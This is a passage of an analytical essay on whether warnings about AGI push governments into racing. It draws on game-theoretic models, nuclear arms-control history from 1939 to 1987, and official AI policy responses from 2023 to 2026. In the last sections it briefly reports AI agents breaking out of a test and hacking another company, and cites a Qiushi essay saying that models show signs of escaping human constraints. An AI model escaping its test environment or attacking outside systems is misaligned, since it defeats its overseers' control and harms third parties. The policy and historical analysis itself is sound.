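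In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust doesn't help. Whether AGI is a trust dilemma depends on what governments want. In the invented example, the government gains nothing by winning except safety from its rival. If the rival complies, cheating only exposes the government to a 15% chance of catastrophe. But if the government values winning alone at more than about 18, cheating becomes worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is therefore more convincing for a state that wants to be safe than for one that wants to dominate.

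Katzke and Futerman's case also doesn't refute the claim that warned states will race. They say that even in a trust dilemma, a state that expects its rival to race should race as well. But they show that governments can avoid the race if they trust each other enough, and that the dangers of racing reduce how much trust they need. If the risk of war lowers the value of racing by 10 at the starting point of the example, the chance of compliance needed falls from 33% to 18%.

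One weakness of the argument is that the people deciding whether to race may not mind the concentration of power, because they expect to hold it. Another is that it assumes states are rational. Katzke and Futerman think two governments could come to trust an agreement largely by showing each other that they are rational, but Lebow describes cases in which leaders ignored clear signs that their plans would fail.

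Their argument is also about superintelligence rather than AGI. They point out that a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from developing it first. Coming second would then be less disastrous, and states would have less reason to race.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and concludes that racing is in nobody's interest. It argues that racing makes nuclear instability more likely and safety research less likely to succeed, that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would be much less dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives a reason to doubt that the winner would gain such an advantage. An attacker could never properly test a plan to destroy all of another country's nuclear weapons at once, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or find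 other ways to deliver them.

Others question whether "race" is the right word. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, conclude that the United States' supposed race with China isn't worth running. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

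These are good reasons for governments not to race, but governments may not accept them. A president who has read Fearon may conclude that the country could survive losing the race, while one who has heard only that AGI will decide the next war may race for a decisive military advantage that doesn't exist.

### Whether people who fear AGI should keep quiet

Some supporters of a pause in AI development worry that warning governments about AGI could make them race to build it, so it might be better not to warn them. They think earlier warnings convinced many people that nobody should build AGI, but also convinced a few that they should build it first. Governments have far more power than the founders of AI companies did, so the same mistake could do more harm. On this view, silence would avoid prompting a government to see AGI as a weapon if it hasn't already.

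The usual reply is that the governments most able to build AGI already know about it. Katzke and Futerman report that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Arbel and Tokson note that the White House later published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". According to AI Frontiers, public policy in the United States and China has tended to speed up AI development.

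Silence could make things worse for a government like this, because officials would still hear about AGI's power from companies and generals but would hear less about its dangers. In the invented example, a government that already fears its rival's victory needs to be 33% sure that the rival will comply before it will hold back if it thinks AGI is fairly dangerous, but only 14% sure if it thinks AGI is much more dangerous. If it doesn't trust its rival at all, it races either way, so the warning does no additional harm.

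But governments can know about AGI to different degrees. A government may want its companies to lead in AI without believing that AGI could win a war. Katzke and Futerman make a similar distinction, and in December 2024 they thought American policy still aimed at a general technological lead rather than at superintelligence. A more vivid warning could push such a government into a race to build AGI, or bring in countries that have so far stayed out. Adding competitors could itself intensify the race, since each lab in Gan's model races harder when there are more labs.

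The case for not warning governments is therefore weak for the United States and China, and somewhat stronger for those that have paid little attention to AGI. The strongest case is for not dwelling on AGI's potential military uses.

A speaker who warns officials about losing control is unlikely to be able to hide how powerful AGI could be for long, because the danger comes from the same abilities that make AGI useful. Trying to hide it could also make officials trust the speaker less, if the ICML model's result about selective disclosure applies to them. The speaker can still choose how much time to give each subject, and an hour on how inspectors would catch a cheat is more likely to help than an hour on how AGI could win a war. At the example's starting point, a government switches from racing to restraint if its confidence in its rival's compliance rises from 20% to 40%, even if its view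 of the danger hasn't changed.

Silence would also leave governments unprepared for a frightening accident. Such an accident might make leaders willing to take steps they would reject today, but perhaps only for a few weeks. If nobody has discussed an agreement with them beforehand, they may not have one ready to sign in that time.

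## How governments have acted on warnings, from the atomic bomb to AI

The longest record of how governments act on warnings comes from the atomic bomb. Scientists have warned governments about it since 1939, and governments have responded by building more weapons and by signing treaties, often at the same time.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb and urging him to speed up American research. Roosevelt started with a committee and a tiny budget, and backed a full-scale effort only after British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. This was a fear appeal that worked. The letter called for the research that led to the bomb, so it is no evidence that warnings misfire. Later events are closer to the worry about AGI, because they suggest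 that a race can continue after the fear that started it has gone. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project carried on. Joseph Rotblat is the only physicist known to have left because of that finding.

### The atomic scientists' campaign

After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control of atomic energy and tried to frighten people into supporting it. The public was already uneasy, but the historian Spencer Weart, quoted in *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, writes that in the first few years people did not fear anything specific or immediate. The scientists described specific dangers. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey told readers of *Collier's* that he was a frightened man and was writing to frighten them too.

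The campaign's best-known book, *One World or None*, came out that spring. It cost a dollar and had 17 contributors, including five Nobel prizewinners. TIME's reviewer found it both calm and hair-raising in *World War III Preview*. It sold more than 100,000 copies, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. In one chapter, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to New York. In another, Louis Ridenour argued that there was no defence against the bomb.

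As a remedy, Einstein proposed in the book an organisation above national governments that could stop any country from waging war, and Szilard discussed whether inspectors could prevent an arms race. But the scientists and their allies disagreed about how much to ask for. According to *Nuclear Protest Movements*, their proposals ranged from international control of nuclear weapons to a world government. In 1946 William Higinbotham of the Federation of American Scientists asked the Ad Council, which runs public-service advertising, to help spread the message. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) attributes that campaign's failure largely to disagreements and disorganisation among the scientists.

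### Who would go first

The American government had its own detailed remedy. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, published a plan shaped largely by Robert Oppenheimer. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could run only the harmless parts of the industry themselves.

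The plan would have made inspectors' work much easier. If countries could own enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found one would have to work out what it was for. Under the plan, any nationally owned plant would break the rules, so finding one would be enough to prove a violation. The authority would also spread its own plants around the world. A country that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its intentions before it had a bomb, and other countries could respond using the plants on theirs. The plan therefore addressed how a government that had been cheated could recover, a question that AGI proposals often leave open.

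Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, and then discuss controls.

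Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and laboratories to outsiders while the United States still had the only bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before any inspector could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan had effectively failed, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

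### What fear explains that rivalry does not

Boyer argues in *By the bomb's early light* that the scientists succeeded in frightening Americans but could not control what the fear led to. Once international control looked hopeless, frightened people were more willing to accept American nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism.

Eugene Rabinowitch came to a similar view. He was a biophysicist who had worked on the bomb in Chicago and then co-founded and edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1951 he wrote, with regret, that scientists had tried to scare people into being rational, but had left many of them either helplessly afraid or full of hatred. Witte's model would predict helpless fear in people who see no remedy. The hatred is more relevant to a race, because people who hate a rival want to be stronger than it.

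The timing of the arms race, however, suggests that fear of the bomb did not start it. Stalin ordered an all-out Soviet programme two weeks after Hiroshima, months before *One World or None* appeared, and nobody had run a campaign to frighten Soviet citizens. The American stockpile grew slowly while the scientists' campaign was at its height, from 9 bombs in 1946 to 13 in 1947. It then rose to 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 and about 300 in 1950. In those years communists took power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin and, in August 1949, it tested its first bomb. (Engineering also played a part, since the early reactors had problems and later designs got more bombs out of the same material.)

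The decision to build the hydrogen bomb is the best evidence of how American leaders reasoned. In October 1949 a committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the government against an all-out effort to build it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting all countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought instruments could probably detect a rival's test from abroad, and that the existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if someone cheated. Truman didn't pursue this remedy. According to a State Department official, he asked his advisers in January 1950 whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and concluded that the United States had no choice.

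Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb resembles the argument about AGI more closely than anything in the health experiments does. He took the danger seriously, and he went ahead because he expected the Soviet Union to. But he didn't need a public campaign to persuade him of the danger, and being told that the Russians could build the bomb seems to have settled the matter.

Fear probably had more influence on what the public would accept. The scientists' claim that there was no defence also helped the other side of the debate. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie started from much the same premise and concluded that a country should deter attack by making sure it could strike back. Readers who accepted the premise but doubted that the Soviet Union would allow inspectors had good reason to prefer Brodie's remedy to Einstein's.

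In 1950 four atomic scientists warned that hydrogen bombs could poison the whole world with radiation. TIME's *Cult of Doom* reports that Lilienthal, who had helped write the plan for international control, replied that the "Oracles of Annihilation" were encouraging hopelessness, futility and confusion. The mood he described is close to what Witte would later call fear control, though he had no data on it. By then the movement had lost much of its support. The Communist-led Stockholm petition, which attacked Western but not Soviet nuclear policy, probably made this worse by letting opponents portray any call for restraint as help for the enemy.

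### Two scares that ended in treaties

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The crisis made both leaders keener to agree on a test ban, which their diplomats had been discussing since 1958. People had worried about radioactive fallout since 1954, when an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. The main obstacle was inspection. Each country could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's borders, but small underground tests looked much like earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground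 tests out of the treaty and finished it in less than two weeks.

This limited treaty did not stop the arms race. Both countries moved their tests underground, and the Soviet Union, humiliated over Cuba, built up its missile forces. France and China refused to join, and China tested its first bomb the following year. The treaty did reduce fallout, the danger ordinary people understood best.

The alarm of the 1980s had a less direct outcome. By 1982 huge crowds were marching for a freeze on nuclear weapons. In March 1983 President Reagan instead proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down missiles in flight. He presented it as a way to stop relying on threats of retaliation for safety, and the United States could pursue it without anyone's agreement. Reagan considered the system defensive, but it looked like preparation for war to Soviet leaders, who feared it would let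 the Americans attack first and then fend off a weakened response.

In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, the television drama that left American opinion on arms control unchanged. He wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. He concluded that the country must do all it could both to keep a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. A frightened leader can evidently want both weapons and an agreement. A month later NATO held an exercise, Able Archer, that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for the start of an attack, though historians disagree about how alarmed they were. Reagan later wrote that he was surprised to learn that the Soviet leadership was genuinely afraid of an American strike.

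The treaty took another four years and depended on a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 strengthened his conviction that nobody could manage a nuclear war. That October, he and Reagan discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine missile defence research to the laboratory and Reagan refused. In 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for a deal on medium-range missiles. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles, 2,692 in all, and let each country's inspectors visit the other's bases.

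Rivalry contributed to that treaty as well. NATO began stationing new missiles in Europe in 1983, which gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a deal. It is therefore hard to say how much of the result came from fear, from bargaining and from the cost of the arms race.

| Episode | Remedy under discussion | How each side could check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | International ownership of mines and dangerous plants | Inspectors throughout both countries | No agreement, and both built bombs |
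| 1949–50 | A pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb | Detection of tests from abroad | The United States never offered it, and both built the weapon |
| 1962–63 | A ban on tests above ground | Detection of tests from abroad | A treaty, while tests continued underground |
| 1983–87 | Elimination of medium-range missiles | Inspectors at agreed sites | A treaty, and the countries destroyed the missiles |

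The two remedies that succeeded were narrow, and neither required a country to trust its rival's word. The hydrogen bomb pledge might have met the same conditions, but Truman did not try it, so a checkable remedy isn't enough if leaders are unwilling to propose it. The two successful remedies also left each side with enough weapons to retaliate, so neither side's cheating would have been fatal to the other. A government that thinks AGI would be decisive can't count on being able to retaliate if a rival cheats.

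### Official responses to AI warnings, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not say what governments should do to reduce the risk.

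Britain responded by hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories agreed to modest measures, including shared research on the risks, national policies and more summits, but not to any limit on development. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models. Two weeks before the summit, the United States had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China, so the two countries were competing over the technology when they signed the declaration.

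A year later, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the recommendation closest to what the argument predicts. It urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project that would race to acquire AGI. But the commissioners were concerned about China, and they treated AGI mainly as a capability that the United States ought to have first. They did not present the programme as a response to the danger of losing control. If warnings about AGI influenced them, it was probably through the claim that AGI would be enormously powerful.

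Three days before that report, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow and provided for no inspectors, but it covered a danger that neither country had any reason to want.

JD Vance gave the clearest statement of the argument by a senior official. In February 2025, as vice-president, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. In May, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read a widely discussed forecast in which AI escapes human control. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI.

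Vance doubted that a rival would stop, which is the second premise of the argument about racing. He didn't deny the danger or attack the forecast. But his remark can't show that the forecast made the administration race. In January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Trump had ordered the government to sustain American dominance in AI, and Vance's speech in Paris also came before the interview. The administration seems to have decided to race before the warning reached it, and the warning seems to have given it no reason to think a pause would work.

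The White House plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, put that policy in writing, with the aim, as quoted by RAND, of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan emphasised fewer regulations, more data centres and stricter enforcement of export controls. It also acknowledged that developers poorly understand how advanced models work, and it recommended testing the models for national security risks and researching how to control them. It included these safety measures as part of the race rather than as an alternative to it.

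Commercial interests complicated even the AI race with China. In the same month, the US government told Nvidia it could resume selling the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The government would hardly have allowed this if its only aim had been to stay ahead. Nvidia wanted the revenue, and some officials hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

### The accord and the hotline

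By September 2026, AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, so the warnings no longer rested only on forecasts. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only a start.

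As Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary. It sets no limit on how capable the companies' systems may become. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed not to stifle the technology and OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent. Basu also describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors, customers and competitors gave these companies ample reason to hurry despite warnings of extinction.

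Three days before the accord, Washington and Beijing had announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But neither government had made clear what kind of incident would justify using it or what each would have to tell the other. The White House said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

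A communication channel can stop an accident from turning into a conflict, so it is useful even to countries that are racing each other. The Cold War link had the same purpose. It did not limit weapons, and the test ban that followed was a separate agreement.

Officials' statements about the danger did not predict their actions. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. Yet Trump agreed to the channel with China and announced the accord. He doubted that AI would cause extinction, but he still wanted fewer incidents and credit for dealing with them.

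Competition continued around the time of the two leaders' friendly summit in Beijing in May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo had accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Such accusations matter for any later agreement because a government that thinks its rival is stealing its models is unlikely to trust that rival to report its own progress.

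### Joint guardrails, and a warning from Beijing

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

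This would go further than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that a general approves a plan and leaves the rest to the software. An inspector would find it hard to tell which a country was doing, because the difference lies in its procedures and code, not in something measurable like the explosions at issue in the early test ban talks.

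Three days before the summit, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had published an unusually frightening essay on its website, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026). The essay says that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves extremely fast, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no single country can deal with such risks.

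The proposed remedies are much milder than the danger. The author wants governments to set red lines, keep AI under human control and leave industry room to experiment. To build trust, the author would start international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. None of the essay's proposals would slow the development of the systems that might threaten human survival. Starting with easy subjects is a reasonable way to deal with distrust, but if AI is improving as fast as the essay suggests, governments may not have time to reach the hard ones.

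The essay may not represent government policy. Jacquesthibs notes that some readers could take it as the journal's own view, although the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An earlier commentary on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), had responded to the July break-in by calling loss of control a real risk. It insisted on governing AI better while developing it, rather than rejecting it, and argued that America's market-led approach was likely to make AI go badly wrong. A reader who accepts this could conclude that the world would be safer if China led, much as Vance feared what would happen if it did.

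Foreign warnings had also reached Chinese readers. By September 10, a state newspaper had reported the fears of Anthropic's researchers, in an article that Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Officials in each country can therefore know that people in the other are worried. This could begin the kind of mutual reassurance that followed the Cuban missile crisis, although a newspaper article does not commit either government to anything.

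| Episode | What officials said about the danger | What they said about the remedy | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | AI could cause catastrophic harm | Study the risks together | Set up testing institutes, while the US tightened chip controls |
| US–China commission, 2024 | China might get ahead | Acquire AGI first | Advised Congress to fund a programme |
| Vance, May 2025 | Discussed AI getting out of control | A pause might fail because of China | Kept to the existing policy |
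| *Winning the Race*, July 2025 | Models are hard to understand and could threaten national security | Dominance, with some safety research | Promoted faster development |
| Accord, September 2026 | Trump dismissed a threat to humanity | Companies should police themselves | Signed a voluntary accord |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | AI has risks and benefits | Talks and an incident channel | Agreed to set up both |
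| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi wanted AI under human control | Joint guardrails | Announced no detailed terms |

The *Qiushi* essay is missing from the table because it is not an official decision.

### How much of the race needed a warning

Many of the competitive actions are easy to explain without any warning about AGI. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States imposed its first sweeping controls on AI chip exports in October 2022, seven months before the extinction statement. Journalists had been describing AI as a contest for years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared four framings of AI: international competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. By 2020, the competition framing appeared about as often as the other three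 combined.

The testing institutes, the incident channel and the accord are harder to explain without warnings or accidents, because governments that cared only about winning would have had little reason to set them up. They could still be token gestures that let governments and companies carry on as before, and the vagueness of the Shenzhen guardrails supports this. But if warnings mainly made governments race, the warnings of 2023 and 2026 would probably have led to large new AGI programmes. The most visible official responses were meetings, tests and promises, though any secret programmes would weaken this evidence.

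Officials in the two countries also interpret US limits on AI chip exports to China in opposite ways. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the limits just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over chips was still unresolved afterwards. An American official might defend the controls as a safety measure, because a larger lead gives American developers more time to be careful. The *Qiushi* essay lists unilateral export controls among the reasons why the major powers trust each other less and struggle to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. If both are right, the controls give American developers more time for safety but make an agreement harder to reach.
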